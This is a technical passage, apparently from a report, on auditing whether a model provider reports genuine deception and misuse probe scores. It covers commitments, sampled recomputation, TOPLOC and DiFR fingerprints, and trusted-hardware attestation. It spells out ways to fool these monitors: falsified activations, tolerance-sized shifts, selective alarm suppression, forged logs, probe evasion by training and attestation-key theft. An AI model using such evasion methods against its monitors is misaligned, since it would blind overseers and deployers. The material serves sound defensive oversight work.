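A deployer that cares about one probe could leave out the SAE, which a provider of a closed model would otherwise have to train and share. The provider would commit to the activation vectors at the probe's layer and to the resulting scores. The auditor's reference would be a list of texts with their genuine scores, the same list the deployer needs for its best canaries. Nobody appears to have tested this version.

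### Checking the calculation instead of its results

*TensorCommitments* (Baser, Sadeghi and colleagues, 2026) describes a check that works on any text, without reference prompts. The provider commits to the activations after every layer of the model and publishes the root. The verifier then picks some layers, and some entries within them. For each entry, the provider reveals its value and the committed activations it was calculated from. The verifier repeats that small calculation with its own copy of the weights and accepts the entry if the two results agree within a tolerance. The verifier doesn't need a graphics card because it never runs the whole model.

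The scheme replaces the ordinary hashes in the tree with commitments based on polynomials, which keep the proofs small. For a Llama 2 13B request that took 10.2 seconds, the provider needed an extra 99 milliseconds and the verifier needed 12 milliseconds. The scheme caught 99% of attempts to skip layers, 92% of attempts to replace weights with a simplified version, and 90% of attempts to pass off 4-bit arithmetic as 16-bit. Its security also depends on a one-time setup, and anyone who kept the secret numbers from that setup could forge proofs.

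If the provider falsified a layer, the chance that the verifier accepts the result is at most

P(accept) = 1 − p·(1 − (1 − ρ)^k)

plus a negligible chance of breaking the cryptography. Here p is the chance that the verifier picks that layer, ρ is the share of the layer's entries that are wrong by more than the tolerance, and k is the number of entries that it checks. With p = 0.5, ρ = 20% and k = 20, the limit is about 51%, almost entirely because the verifier may not pick the layer. With p = 1 it is about 1%. A deployer of probe scores should therefore have the verifier check the probe's own layer every time, and pick others at random.

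Baser and colleagues aim to catch changes that alter the model's output. This is the wrong target for probe scores, because a provider can falsify a score without changing the reply. In one test, the simulated provider knew how the verifier chose which layers to check. When the verifier always checked the same layers, the provider changed other layers and the verifier missed every change, but only 4% of the changes altered the output. When the verifier chose layers at random, it missed 20% of the changes, and 11% of all attempted changes both escaped detection and altered the output. The fixed choice was better by the paper's measure, but the random choice is better for a deployer who relies on probe scores, because it missed far fewer changes overall.

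Even a verifier that picks entries at random would often miss a small change to the activations. In an earlier example, a provider lowered a token's score from 0.92 to 0.60 by changing one entry of its activation vector. If the vector has 4,000 entries and the verifier checks 100 of them, it finds the false one only 2.5% of the time. The provider could also spread the change over all 4,000 entries. If the probe's weights have an average size of 0.1, shifting each entry by about 0.005 in the direction that lowers the score has the same effect, and shifts that small might fall within the tolerance. These figures come from arithmetic because the paper's experiments did not include probes.

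| Scheme | What the provider commits to | What the verifier compares it with | What the verifier needs | Extra time for the provider |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sun and colleagues | Nothing, but it sends a vector for each prompt | A prediction that depends on a secret | Two small networks and the secret | Under 0.01 seconds per prompt |
| Liu | 32 features per token | Reference values from 96 prompts | Reference values from the true model | 2.1% in batches of 32 |
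| Baser and colleagues | Activations after every layer | Its own calculation of sampled entries | The model's weights | About 1% |

In another scheme, TOPLOC, the provider commits to the 128 largest final-layer activations every 32 tokens. *VeriLLM* (2025) points out that a trusted party must run the model again to check them.

### What a deployer of probe scores gains

A commitment prevents the provider from rewriting its records later. Suppose a customer sues three months after a harmful reply, and the provider wants to claim the score was lower or blame an older version of the probe. If it committed to the score, the activations and the probe version when it sent the reply, it can no longer change any of them. This makes it harder to hide alarms whose consequences become clear only later. A commitment doesn't help if the provider can tell immediately which alarms will be awkward, because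 the provider can then falsify the record before committing to it.

For this to work, each leaf should contain everything that someone would need to check the score later:

- a hash of the full token sequence, including the system prompt and hidden reasoning
- the versions of the model and the probe
- the token's position, activations and score

The deployer should store the signed roots itself, or have the provider publish them in a log that nobody can edit. The contract should treat a failure to open a position as a failed check. Otherwise, the provider could claim to have lost the records that would expose it.

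A commitment also forces the provider to keep its records consistent. If it commits to the true activations and a false score, anyone who knows the probe and sees both can recompute the score and find the mismatch. To avoid that, the provider must also commit to false activations that match the false score, as in the earlier example.

Baser and colleagues also note that their own scheme binds a provider to a record but doesn't establish where the record came from. To check whether the activations were genuine when the provider committed to them, someone has to run the agreed model on the committed text, or the provider has to prove that it did so.

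## Recomputing a random sample of scores

Anyone with the model's weights can check a reported score by running the same text through the model and applying the agreed probe. Checking every request this way would take a lot of compute, so the usual proposal is to check a random sample.

### The audit, step by step

1. For each request, the provider logs the full token sequence, the score and the versions of the model and probe. It commits to the log, for example with a Merkle tree, and sends the commitment to the deployer.
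2. Only then does the deployer or an auditor draw a random sample of requests.
3. The provider opens the sampled records. The auditor checks them against the commitment, and checks the visible text against the deployer's own copy of the conversation.
4. The auditor confirms that the hash of the weights matches the score specification, then feeds the whole token sequence through the model in one pass.
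5. The auditor takes the activations from the agreed layer and positions, applies the probe and compares the result with the reported score.

The deployer should also check that the number of records in the log matches the number of requests it sent, because otherwise the provider could leave out records with false scores. The provider may worry that the deployer will pick requests that support a complaint. To prevent either side from steering the choice, each can commit to a secret random number and reveal it later, and a public formula can turn the sum of the two numbers into a sample.

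The single pass in step 4 keeps the extra computing small. *Verifying LLM Inference to Detect Model Weight Exfiltration* (Rinberg, Karvonen et al., 2025) estimates that a model typically processes 3 to 10 times as many tokens per second when reading a text in one pass as when writing one. If writing replies takes up nearly all of the provider's computing, rerunning 1% of requests adds only about 0.1% to 0.3% to the total. The percentage is higher for requests with long prompts and short replies, because the model also read the prompt in one pass the first time.

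### Who can do the recomputing

If the model is open, the deployer can do the audit itself by running its own copy. *DiFR* (Karvonen, Reuter and colleagues, 2025) used this approach to check the replies of five companies that served Llama 3.1 8B. It did not check probe scores, but a deployer that knows the probe could use the same copy to check both.

If the model is closed, an outside auditor needs access to its weights to recompute the scores. *Securing External Deeper-than-black-box* (2025) describes "de facto white-box" access, which lets outsiders run processes on a model's internals without copying its weights. An audit of probe scores requires less access, because the auditor only has to run one version of the model on a list of texts and read one layer, and doesn't need to retrain the model or take away anything except the results.

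Outside evaluators have been asking for access to activations for other reasons. Apollo Research, a company that tests models for deception, argues in *The Need for Deeper, White-Box Access* (2026) that evaluators need activations to find out whether a model recognises that it is being tested but doesn't say so. Under the EU's Code of Practice for general-purpose AI, a developer's in-house evaluators should have access to activations where appropriate. In May 2026, when Apollo Research published its argument, outside evaluators still had only the access that each company chose to offer.

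In September 2026, frontier AI companies committed to widening outside evaluators' access to training, evaluation and deployment to a level similar to employees', according to Apollo Research's *Principles for Embedded Evaluations* (2026). *Towards embedded evaluations for AI monitoring* (monika_j and Hobbhahn, 2026) reports that Apollo Research had announced a first pilot with OpenAI by November. *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI*, also published in September by the AI governance research organisation GovAI, recommends that such assessments run continuously, with detailed public reports at least every quarter and a clear procedure for escalating problems.

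These evaluators study how dangerous a model is and how well its developer controls it. A deployer would have to negotiate a separate contract for them to open customers' logs and recompute scores. That contract could borrow from the security terms that *Developing a Framework for Secure Third-Party Access to Frontier AI* (Hurel, Glantz and Cuthbert, 2026) recommends for all outside evaluators, such as a fixed end date, the minimum necessary permissions and as little data as possible. For a score audit, that could mean access to only the sampled records for a few days each quarter.

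Government institutes are another option, but a deployer can't count on them. Hurel and colleagues note that the UK's AI Security Institute assessed 30 models between 2023 and 2025, and that its US counterpart tests models under voluntary agreements. ITPro's *Anthropic reportedly withholds access to Mythos 5.1 from UK safety testing body* cites a Financial Times report that in September 2026 Anthropic declined to give the UK institute Claude Mythos 5.1 for testing before release, although it gave similar US organisations access. The Next Web's *Anthropic skipped UK pre-release tests for Mythos 5.1, the FT reports* points out that the institute had received an earlier Mythos model in April and had just tested OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra. Anthropic's refusal may therefore have been a single decision rather than a policy. Checking one customer's scores would also be a new kind of work for these institutes.

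The remaining option is a clean room, a separate machine on the provider's premises that the auditor supervises. Rinberg and colleagues propose a similar arrangement, in which an isolated server reruns requests to detect whether an attacker has taken over the main servers and is hiding stolen weights in the replies. In their setting the provider is the victim, so it can run the isolated server itself. A provider that falsifies scores could make such a server return matching false results if it controlled the server, because by then it knows which requests are in the sample. The auditor therefore has to install the software, check the hash of the weights before revealing the sample, and keep the machine off the network until the comparison is finished.

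### How many scores to check

Suppose that the provider has processed N requests and falsified K of the scores, and that the auditor checks n requests at random. Each false score has a chance of 1 − n/N of staying out of the sample. The chance that all of them do is about

P(miss) = (1 − n/N)^K

If the provider falsifies 0.5% of the scores for 100,000 requests, K is 500, and about 920 checks give a 99% chance of finding at least one false score.

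| False scores among 100,000 | Checks needed for a 99% chance of finding one |
|---|---|
| 5,000 | 90 |
| 500 | 920 |
| 100 | 4,500 |
| 10 | 37,000 |

When the provider falsifies a fixed share of scores, the number of checks needed hardly depends on the volume of traffic. Catching a provider that falsifies 0.5% of a million scores takes about 920 checks. But if the provider suppresses only the 10 alarms that matter most, the auditor has to recompute the scores for 37% of all requests, whatever the volume. Even if each rerun takes only one pass, that could add 4% to 12% to the total computation.

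A clean sample sets an upper limit on the cheating. If 920 random checks find no false scores, the auditor can say with 95% confidence that fewer than about 0.33% of all scores are false. The provider could still have falsified up to about 330 of every 100,000 scores. If 5,500 of those 100,000 were genuine alarms, it could have suppressed about 6% of them.

Regular audits help against a provider that keeps suppressing a few alarms. Suppose it suppresses 10 alarms a month out of 100,000 requests, and the auditor checks 3,700 of those requests each month. Each audit has a 31% chance of finding a suppressed alarm, but the chance of finding at least one within a year is about 99%.

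### Sampling suspicious requests more heavily

The deployer can do much better by guessing where the suppressed alarms are. It has the text of every conversation, so it can use its own text classifier to pick out the requests most likely to warrant an alarm. It can also add requests that led to complaints and requests whose reported scores fell just below the threshold.

Suppose this produces 2,000 suspicious requests, including 8 of the 10 suppressed alarms. Checking about 880 of them gives a 99% chance of finding at least one suppressed alarm, while sampling from all traffic takes 37,000 checks to reach the same chance. If the group includes only 3 of the 10, the auditor needs about 1,570 checks, still far fewer than 37,000.

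This fails if the classifier misses all the suppressed alarms, and a deception probe may well raise alarms that no text classifier would. A provider that knew how the deployer chose its suspicious requests could also suppress alarms only outside that group. The deployer should therefore keep its method secret until the provider has committed to the scores, and use some of its checks on the other 98,000 requests. If all 10 suppressed alarms are among those, 920 checks have only about a 9% chance of including one, but they still protect against larger-scale falsification.

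Uneven sampling also means the auditor has to estimate the number of false scores in each group separately, then add the estimates. Suppose the auditor checks 1,000 of the 2,000 suspicious requests and finds 4 false scores, then checks 980 of the other 98,000 and finds 1. The first group probably contains about 8 false scores and the second about 100, for a total of 108. Pooling the checks and applying the rate of 5 in 1,980 to all 100,000 requests would give about 250. Because a single false score accounts for about 100 of the 108, the auditor should report the estimate with a wide margin of error.

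### Why honest reruns give slightly different scores

An honest provider's score will often differ from the auditor's in the last few digits. Computers round after each addition, so the order of the additions can change the result. Suppose a computer keeps three significant digits. If it adds 1,000 + 4 + 4 from left to right, rounding removes each 4 and it gets 1,000. If it adds the two 4s first, it gets 1,000 + 8, which rounds to 1,010. The common 16-bit format bf16 keeps only two or three significant digits, and a model performs many thousands of additions to compute one activation vector.

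A server processes several customers' requests in one batch, and the order of the additions may depend on the batch's size, which changes from moment to moment. Different graphics cards, software versions and ways of dividing a model among several cards also change the order. In a mixture-of-experts model, which sends each token to a few of its many subnetworks, other requests in the batch can affect which subnetworks process a token.

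Small differences in the activations can change a whole reply, because one different token changes everything that follows. Karvonen and colleagues cite a test by He and Thinking Machines Lab in which a large Qwen3 model answered the same prompt 1,000 times, always choosing the most likely token, and produced 80 different replies. The auditor avoids this problem by rerunning the model on the logged text instead of asking for a new reply, so only the small differences in the activations remain.

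*TOPLOC* (Ong, Di Ferrante and colleagues, 2025) measured these differences on Llama 3.1 8B, at the 2,048th token of 2,000 replies. It compared the activations' exponents, the parts of the stored numbers that give their rough size. The exponents in the original run and the rerun matched for 99.5% of the 128 largest activations, but for only 91.5% of all 4,096. Rounding mostly disturbs activations near zero, where two large numbers have almost cancelled out. Errors also grew moderately with the length of the text.

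Nobody appears to have published the same measurement for probe scores, but simple arithmetic gives a rough estimate of how much rounding would change them. Suppose that a probe has 4,000 weights of size 0.1, and that rounding gives each activation entry an independent random error of about 0.005. These errors partly cancel, so w·h changes by about 0.1 × 0.005 × √4,000, or 0.03, which would move a score of 0.92 by about 0.002. In the earlier example, shifts of the same size took the score from 0.92 to 0.60 because they all lowered it and so did not cancel. Comparing the final scores would reveal such shifts.

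### Setting the tolerance

The tolerance should be based on how much scores vary between honest runs. To measure this, the auditor computes scores for several hundred texts on every type of hardware and software the provider is allowed to use, with both small and large batches. Karvonen and colleagues set their limits this way, by pooling honest runs from several configurations.

Comparing the values before the sigmoid, w·h + b, is better than comparing the scores, because the sigmoid shrinks differences near 0 and 1. A difference of 0.1 before the sigmoid changes a score near 0.5 by 0.025, but a score near 0.99 by only 0.001. The provider should log the unrounded value of w·h + b even if it reports a rounded score.

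The limit also has to allow for the number of checks. If 1 in 1,000 honest scores falls outside the tolerance, an audit of 920 scores has about a 60% chance of at least one false mismatch and about a 0.3% chance of five or more. The parties can agree to treat several mismatches as a failure, or choose a wider tolerance and investigate every mismatch.

Any tolerance lets a dishonest provider alter scores slightly without being caught. If the threshold is 0.65 and the tolerance is 0.02, the provider can report a genuine score of 0.655 as 0.64, which suppresses the alarm and still passes the check. To detect this, the auditor must correct for any constant difference between its own machine and the provider's, then look at the direction of the remaining differences. Rounding errors should push borderline scores up about as often as down, so the chance that rounding alone would make 20 borderline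 scores all slightly too low is about one in a million.

Which runs count as honest is partly a policy choice. Karvonen and colleagues found that, with the mixture-of-experts model Qwen3 30B-A3B, one widely used software package produced differences about as large as those from storing part of the server's working memory at 8-bit precision. They left that package out of their main comparison because including it would have made real changes harder to detect. A deployer could likewise approve a short list of configurations and treat everything else as a mismatch.

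If the provider and auditor use identical hardware and software that always adds numbers in the same order, the auditor can require the scores to match exactly. Horace He and Thinking Machines Lab showed that this is largely possible. Karvonen and colleagues expect providers to keep using varied hardware, so most auditors will still need to allow a tolerance.

### TOPLOC: fingerprints of the largest activations

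An auditor may want to check the activations as well as the score, for instance to find out whether a wrong score came from the model or from the probe. Researchers have developed short fingerprints of the activations for this, so the provider doesn't have to store complete activation vectors.

TOPLOC relies on large entries being stable. Every 32 tokens, the provider takes the 128 largest entries of the last layer's activation vector. It finds a polynomial that gives each entry's value when evaluated at that entry's position, and stores the polynomial's 128 coefficients. This fingerprint takes 258 bytes, compared with about 262,000 for all the activations over 32 tokens. The auditor reruns the text, finds the 128 largest entries in its own activations and compares them with the values from the polynomial. The fingerprint fails if more than 38 exponents differ, or if the remaining digits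 have a mean difference above 10 units or a median difference above 8.

In the tests by Ong and colleagues, honest runs on different graphics cards and with different software had at most 28 mismatches among the 128 exponents. When the provider used another model, at least 125 did not match. Adding a short hidden instruction to praise tacos caused at least 67 mismatches. The limit of 38 separated honest runs from these changes without error. But the gap was small when the model ran at 8-bit precision, and they warn that slight fine-tuning and minor prompt changes would be harder to detect.

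### DiFR: checking tokens and activations

Karvonen and colleagues developed two methods that detect smaller changes. One, Token-DiFR, uses only the text and the random seed, a number that determines the random choices the model makes while writing. To choose a token, many servers add random noise to the model's raw score for each candidate and pick the one with the highest total. An auditor who knows the seed can generate the same noise and work out which token the model should have picked.

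Suppose token A has a raw score of 5.0 and noise of 0.3, while token B has a raw score of 4.6 and noise of 0.9. The totals are 5.3 and 5.5, so an honest server picks B. If the reply contains A instead, the gap is 0.2, which rounding might explain. A token with a total of 2.1 would leave a gap of 3.4, which is much harder to explain. The auditor averages these gaps over many tokens. In honest runs, more than 98% of tokens matched exactly.

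The other method, Activation-DiFR, compares activations after the provider and the auditor have each used the same random matrix to compress every activation vector into a few numbers. The auditor then measures the distance between the two results. Random compression roughly preserves distances, so vectors that differ noticeably usually still differ once compressed. The provider has to send its compressed numbers with its replies, but it doesn't need to share the random seed it uses to choose tokens.

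Karvonen and colleagues tested both methods on three open models with up to 30 billion parameters. The table gives AUROCs for telling changed runs from honest ones on Qwen3 30B-A3B, the hardest of the three models.

| Change by the provider | Token-DiFR | Activation-DiFR |
|---|---|---|
| Weights stored in 4 bits | 0.9993 with 300 tokens | 0.9997 with 2 tokens |
| Stored results for earlier tokens kept in 8 bits | 0.9976 with 3,000 tokens | 0.9982 with 8 tokens |
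| Slightly more random choice of tokens | 0.77 with 10,000 tokens | No reliable detection |

Activation-DiFR detected 4-bit compression from only two tokens. An auditor who tolerates very few false alarms should use four, because when Karvonen and colleagues counted only false-alarm rates below 1%, the figure was 0.985 with two tokens and 1.000 with four. Activation-DiFR also needed 25% to 75% less data than TOPLOC for the same accuracy. Token-DiFR detected the slightly more random choice of tokens only when the auditor used the same hardware and software as the provider, or averaged the gaps differently.

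These experiments show that an auditor can detect a compressed model from very little text. None of them involved probes, so they don't show that a compressed model would give wrong probe scores. In Duan's tests, lower precision seldom made a probe's ranking much worse. A matching fingerprint doesn't guarantee a genuine score either, because the provider could have computed the correct activations and then changed the score. The auditor should always recompute the score and, if it differs from the reported one, use the fingerprints to find out why.

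### Matching activations don't prove who wrote the text

Like Liu's scheme, comparing activations can't catch a provider that writes the reply with a small model and then runs the advertised model over the finished text. Matching activations show only that the advertised model could have produced them from that text. Ong and colleagues acknowledge this limit of TOPLOC, and Activation-DiFR has it too.

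This is enough for many probe scores. When a misuse probe scores the user's prompt, the genuine score is whatever the agreed model and probe give for that text, which is what the auditor has recomputed. The same applies to a probe that looks for dangerous content in a reply, since instructions for making a weapon are just as dangerous if a smaller model wrote them. The score is still right in that case, though the deployer may object to having paid for the wrong model.

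Which model wrote the reply matters much more for a deception score, because the score should reflect what that model was computing as it wrote. The auditor can add Token-DiFR to check this. A reply from a smaller model would contain many tokens that the advertised model would not have picked with the logged seed, so the average gap should be large. The auditor needs the seed for each request and the provider's exact method of choosing tokens. Karvonen and colleagues did not test Token-DiFR on speculative decoding, a common way to speed up replies in which a small model drafts tokens and the large one accepts or rejects them.

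If the provider won't share seeds, the deployer can ask for replies at temperature zero, where the model always picks the most likely token. But a dishonest provider could run the advertised model only at that setting, so the check would not cover requests at other temperatures.

Token-DiFR also helps detect a false log. A provider that wants to report a low score could search for a hidden system prompt that makes the genuine model and probe produce that score, then log the prompt as if it had been used for the original reply. The rerun would match the false score, but the reply's tokens would no longer follow from the logged prompt and seed, so a large enough change to the prompt should produce large gaps. A simpler defence is to fix the system prompt's hash in the specification. The token check is then needed only for hidden text that changes with each request.

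### After a mismatch

If a recomputed score doesn't match the reported one, the auditor should first check for its own mistakes by confirming the model and probe versions and rerunning the text on the same type of hardware the provider used. If the mismatch remains, the auditor should find where the two computations first differ.

| First difference | Possible fault | Possible fraud |
|---|---|---|
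| Token sequence | An outdated chat template | An invented system prompt |
| Activations | Unapproved hardware, or activations from another customer's request | A cheaper model, or false activations |
| Probe output | An old probe version or the wrong layer | A lowered offset b |
| Reported score | A score attached to the wrong request | A suppressed alarm |

Every row has an innocent explanation, and real services have had similar faults. In the comparison of five companies serving Llama 3.1 8B, replies from three companies differed more from the reference copy than replies from the other two. Karvonen and colleagues looked more closely at two of the three, Cerebras and DeepInfra, and found that both used an earlier Llama chat template with an older system prompt. They concluded that this probably explained much of the difference. An auditor who saw only the numbers might have accused both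 companies of serving a degraded model.

Karvonen and colleagues also describe a 2025 bug at Anthropic that went unnoticed for weeks. It prevented the model from picking the most likely tokens, so some replies to English prompts contained Thai or Chinese characters, and some code had obvious syntax errors. Anthropic had no reason to want this, and disclosed the bug itself. Recomputing probe scores would probably have missed it, because the activations and scores for the strange text could still have been correct. Token-DiFR is designed to find this kind of error, and in simulations it detected bugs that affected only 1% of tokens.

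When Moonshot AI, the developer of Kimi K2, compared companies serving that model, some vendors' use of external tools was only 61% to 72% similar to that of a reference version. A customer would have had to examine those vendors' configurations to find out whether they had made mistakes or were saving money.

The pattern of mismatches across many requests is better evidence of intent than any single mismatch. A fault usually affects every request that passes through the same server or software version, whatever its score, and it often starts with an update. Fraud is more likely to affect only certain scores, such as those that should raise an alarm. Suppose that 5.5% of requests in a random sample deserve an alarm, and the auditor finds three mismatches, all of them on those requests. If a fault affected requests at random, all three mismatches would fall on those requests only about once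 in 6,000 times. Some faults, such as software that cuts off values above a limit, affect only high scores, so the auditor should ask for the code before drawing a conclusion. The direction of the errors is weaker evidence, because an innocent change of template can also lower every score.

To see the pattern, the auditor should draw a larger sample, with more requests from the same server, day and software version, and more with high recomputed scores. The provider should have to keep the logs and old model versions until the auditor has finished, and explain the cause within an agreed time. The auditor can test the explanation by reproducing the fault. For example, if an outdated template caused it, rerunning the texts with that template should give the reported scores.

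Ong and colleagues warn that a customer could also make an honest provider fail the check by searching for prompts that produce unusually large rounding errors. The auditor can limit this by sampling at random from all traffic, and can rerun a suspicious text on several approved machines to see whether honest results vary by as much as the mismatch.

The deployer can act before knowing whether the errors were deliberate. A score made wrong by a bug is as useless for blocking a reply as a falsified one, so the deployer should stop relying on the scores until the provider has fixed the problem and passed a new audit. It should also have the auditor recompute the scores reported since the last clean audit, starting with suspicious requests and those just below the threshold, and it should send any missed alarms to its reviewers. Later decisions depend on the cause. A provider that reports its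 own fault and corrects the scores might only have to accept more frequent audits, while selective suppression of alarms would justify ending the contract.

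## Running the model and probe in trusted hardware

Unlike an audit, which recomputes some of the scores after the provider reports them, trusted hardware is meant to give the deployer evidence about every score as it arrives, without the provider having to share the model's weights. The provider runs the model and probe in a trusted execution environment (TEE), an isolated area of a computer that the machine's operator isn't supposed to be able to read or alter. The hardware then signs a statement, called an attestation, about which program produced the score.

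On current servers, the TEE is usually a confidential virtual machine. A server normally runs several virtual machines under a program called the hypervisor, which can ordinarily read all their memory. Intel's TDX and AMD's SEV-SNP encrypt each virtual machine's memory with keys that never leave the processor, so the hypervisor can read only encrypted data. NVIDIA's H100 and later data-centre GPUs have a matching mode that encrypts data sent between the GPU and the processor.

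### From launch to signed score

Nobody appears to have published tests of a system that attests probe scores, but existing systems perform each necessary step for other kinds of output.

1. The provider publishes the code that runs the model, reads the agreed layer, applies the probe and combines the token scores. The code contains the expected hashes of the model's weights and of the probe. Anyone can build the program and calculate its hash.
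2. The provider starts the program in a confidential virtual machine. The hardware hashes the program as it loads, which produces the launch measurement.
3. The program checks that the GPU is genuine and in confidential mode, and opens an encrypted connection to it.
4. The program loads the weights and the probe, hashes them, and stops if either hash differs from the expected one.
5. The deployer sends a request with a fresh random number.
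6. The program computes the reply and the score, and hashes them together with the request and the random number.
7. The hardware signs the launch measurement and this hash together. The provider sends the signed attestation with the reply and score.

The signature is only as trustworthy as the key that made it. *Proof of Cloud* (Rezabek, Kilbourn and colleagues, 2025) describes how Intel certifies its keys. Each processor derives a key from a secret in its hardware and from its firmware version, and Intel issues a certificate for that key. The processor uses this key to certify a second key, which signs the attestations. A TDX attestation has 64 bytes for the program's own data, enough for the hash from step 6.

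The GPU has its own certificate chain. In *Blueprint, Bootstrap, and Bridge*, Gu, Valdez and colleagues (2026) traced five certificates from an H100's signing key back to NVIDIA. The GPU's report contains up to 64 measurements of its firmware and settings, and the checking software compares these with values NVIDIA publishes.

| What the deployer checks | What it compares this with | What a mismatch suggests |
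|---|---|---|
| Signature and certificates | The chip maker's public key | The report didn't come from a genuine chip |
| Firmware version | The chip maker's list of fixed versions | Known attacks may work |
| Launch measurement | The hash of the published program | A different program ran |
| GPU evidence | NVIDIA's published values | The GPU was altered or unprotected |
| Hash of request, reply and score | The deployer's own copies | Somebody changed one of them |
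| Random number | The number it sent | The provider reused an old report |

*PAL\*M* (Chantasantitam, Caulfield and colleagues, 2026) reports that producing a separate attestation for each answer took 0.7 to 0.8 seconds on a machine with Intel TDX and an H100. The program could instead create a key pair when it starts, include the public key in a single attestation, and sign each score with the private key. This takes far less time, but anyone who reads the private key can then sign false scores.

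Checking the machine when the connection opens doesn't guarantee that everything arriving afterwards comes from that machine. SC Media's *Confidential computing’s remote attestation protocol may have fundamental flaw* (2026) reports that researchers led by Muhammad Usama Sardar at TU Dresden tested seven ways of tying an attestation to an encrypted connection. None stopped an attacker from diverting the connection to a different machine after the client had verified the right one. If every score has its own signature, a diverted connection could still expose the request, but the second machine shouldn't be able to sign a false score.

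### Which claims an attestation supports

If the hardware works as intended, an attestation supports the claim about the model, because the program won't run with any other weights. It also supports the claim about the activations better than an audit that only compares activations does, because the published code shows that the same model both writes the reply and supplies the activations.

The attestation also covers the probe and the score, since the program contains the probe's hash and the signature covers the program's output. But the provider can still withhold results. It could run a request five times and send only the reply with the lowest deception score. That score would be genuine, but the deployer would get a false picture of how often the model deceives. The program can refuse a random number it has already seen, but the provider could get around this by starting several copies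 of the program.

Trusted hardware protects the score only if the probe runs inside the measured program. Otherwise, the activations leave the protected area, and the provider can change them on the way or ignore them and make up a score. The attestation would still show that the right model produced the reply, which might lead a deployer to trust the unprotected score that came with it.

If the provider keeps the code secret, the launch measurement is the hash of a program that the deployer can't read. The deployer can't tell from a stable hash whether the program runs the probe or just gives every text a score of 0.2. An auditor could read the code, build it and tell the deployer which measurement to expect, but would have to repeat this for each new version. The weights and the probe can stay secret, because the deployer needs only their hashes. But matching hashes don't show that the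 probe is accurate, or that the provider didn't prepare the weights to make the probe give wrong scores.

### A working system for safety filters

*Proof-of-Guardrail in AI Agents and What (Not) to Trust from It* describes the closest system built so far. A developer places a private AI agent inside a public program, which passes the agent's inputs and outputs through a safety filter. The hardware measures the public program at launch, and the developer then loads the agent as secret input. Users can therefore check that the filter ran, without seeing how the agent works. A provider of probe scores could load a secret system prompt the same way.

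The system ran on Nitro Enclaves, Amazon's version of a TEE. The researchers simulated a dishonest developer who changed a line of the filter's code (10 trials), a byte of the attestation (100 trials) or the agent's response (100 trials). Verification caught every change. These trials confirm that the hashes and signatures work, but they did not include attacks on the hardware.

Running inside the enclave made the filters and the agent's responses 25% to 38% slower. Creating an attestation added about 0.1 seconds, and checking one took 5 milliseconds. The server cost $0.192 an hour, compared with $0.0104 for an ordinary one that could run the same agent. The difference was mainly because everything in the enclave has to fit in memory.

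However, the language models ran elsewhere. The agent called GPT-5.1 through an outside service, and one of the two filters did the same with Llama Guard 3, a model that classifies unsafe text. The attestation showed that the program had sent the text to the service, but not which model the service ran. A probe can't work like this, because it needs the model's activations, which exist only where the model runs. The delay of 25% to 38% is therefore a poor guide to how much a TEE would slow down a large model and its probe.

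According to the paper, developers shouldn't present such an attestation as proof of safety. Llama Guard 3 caught only 54% of the unsafe texts in its test, and a malicious developer can study a public filter to find ways around it. A provider could likewise train its model to evade a known probe.

### What confidential GPUs cost

In *Benchmarking Confidential Computing Performance on NVIDIA Blackwell GPUs*, Asad and Grunseid (2026) measured how much protection slows models that run inside the protected area. They ran the same workloads on one server with eight B200 GPUs, with protection on and off. With well-configured software, protection reduced throughput by about 1% to 3%. For a model of 229 billion parameters, the loss was about 1.5% on four GPUs and 3% on eight. With standard, unmodified software, the loss was often 30% to 40%.

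Most of the difference came from sending instructions from the processor to the GPU. Sending one instruction took 3.5 microseconds without protection and 15.7 with it, because the protected GPU encrypts its command channel. In a test program that sent about 181 instructions for each step of text generation, each step took 2.4 times as long with protection. When the software recorded all the instructions in advance and sent them as one bundle, protection made each step only 4% longer.

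The same arithmetic gives a rough estimate for a probe. If the probe needs one separate instruction per step, it would add 15.7 microseconds to a 2.6-millisecond step, or about 0.6%. Copying the activations to the processor at every step could add much more time, because the GPU has to encrypt them and the software may have to wait. It would be better to include the probe in the bundle and copy out only the score. Tinfoil's earlier report that reading a model's layers added little overhead is consistent with this, but Asad and Grunseid didn't test any probes.

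They also didn't measure the time needed for attestation or test whether the protection can withstand an attack. Both work at Confidential.ai, which sells confidential computing, so they have an interest in showing that it adds little overhead. They note that NVIDIA has reported a similar result, but NVIDIA sells the GPUs. A deployer should ask the provider for measurements with its own model and software.

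### Attesting the acceptance test

A hash in an attestation identifies a probe but doesn't show how well it performed. TEEs can also tie a test result to the model that later answers requests.

*Attestable Audits* (Schnabl, Hugenroth and colleagues, 2025) describes a way to test a model when the auditor and the provider don't trust each other. The auditor sends encrypted test code and data to a trusted execution environment (TEE), and the provider sends the encrypted model. The TEE runs the test, then signs a statement containing the result and the hashes of the model, the code and the data. Anyone can look up the statement in a public log. When the model goes into service, a second TEE checks that its hash matches the one in the statement, and signs each answer together with the prompt and the test result.

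For probe scores, the signed result could include the probe's hash and its detection and false-alarm rates from the acceptance test. The provider never sees the test texts, so the auditor could reuse them after the next update, which an ordinary test doesn't allow.

Schnabl and colleagues tested their design with Llama 3.1 8B, compressed to 4 bits, on Amazon servers without confidential GPUs. The model ran about 100 times slower than on an ordinary GPU, at 1.84 tokens per second instead of 202. Processing 100,000 tokens cost $5.80 in the enclave, $2.61 on a similar server without one, and $0.12 on the GPU. They expected confidential GPUs to reduce the overhead to about five times.

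Chantasantitam and colleagues have since built a system that includes a confidential GPU. Their attestations cover test results, single answers and whole conversations. Attesting a single answer from Llama 3.1 8B increased the time from 14.5 to 43.3 seconds, mostly because the system had to hash 15 gigabytes of weights. For a session of 50 prompts, the time rose only from 227 to 256 seconds. A service that hashes the weights once and keeps them in protected memory could spread the hashing delay over many thousands of requests.

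Testing the model on MMLU, a large set of multiple-choice questions, took 7.9 minutes instead of 7.7 when the questions fit in protected memory. When the system read the questions from an ordinary disk, it had to hash each one before using it, and the time rose from 7.8 to 8.8 minutes. A probe's test set of a few thousand texts should easily fit in memory.

### The provider may control the machine

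Chip makers designed confidential computing mainly for customers who rent servers in a data centre. These customers may distrust the data centre's software, but they rely on its owner to keep attackers away from the hardware. A provider of probe scores may own the server that it wants the deployer to trust. Nobody would then prevent the provider from opening the case, attaching a device or installing old firmware.

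*TEE.fail* (Chuang, Seto and colleagues, 2026) describes a device, built for less than $1,000, that sits between a server's processor and its memory and records the encrypted traffic. Current server processors encrypt the same data at the same address in the same way every time, so repeated patterns reveal information. Chuang and colleagues used these patterns to recover an Intel attestation key from a machine that Intel's own service rated as fully up to date. With that key, they could sign reports for programs that weren't running in a TEE. They also passed NVIDIA's check using an attestation from a different computer, while running their own workload without protection.

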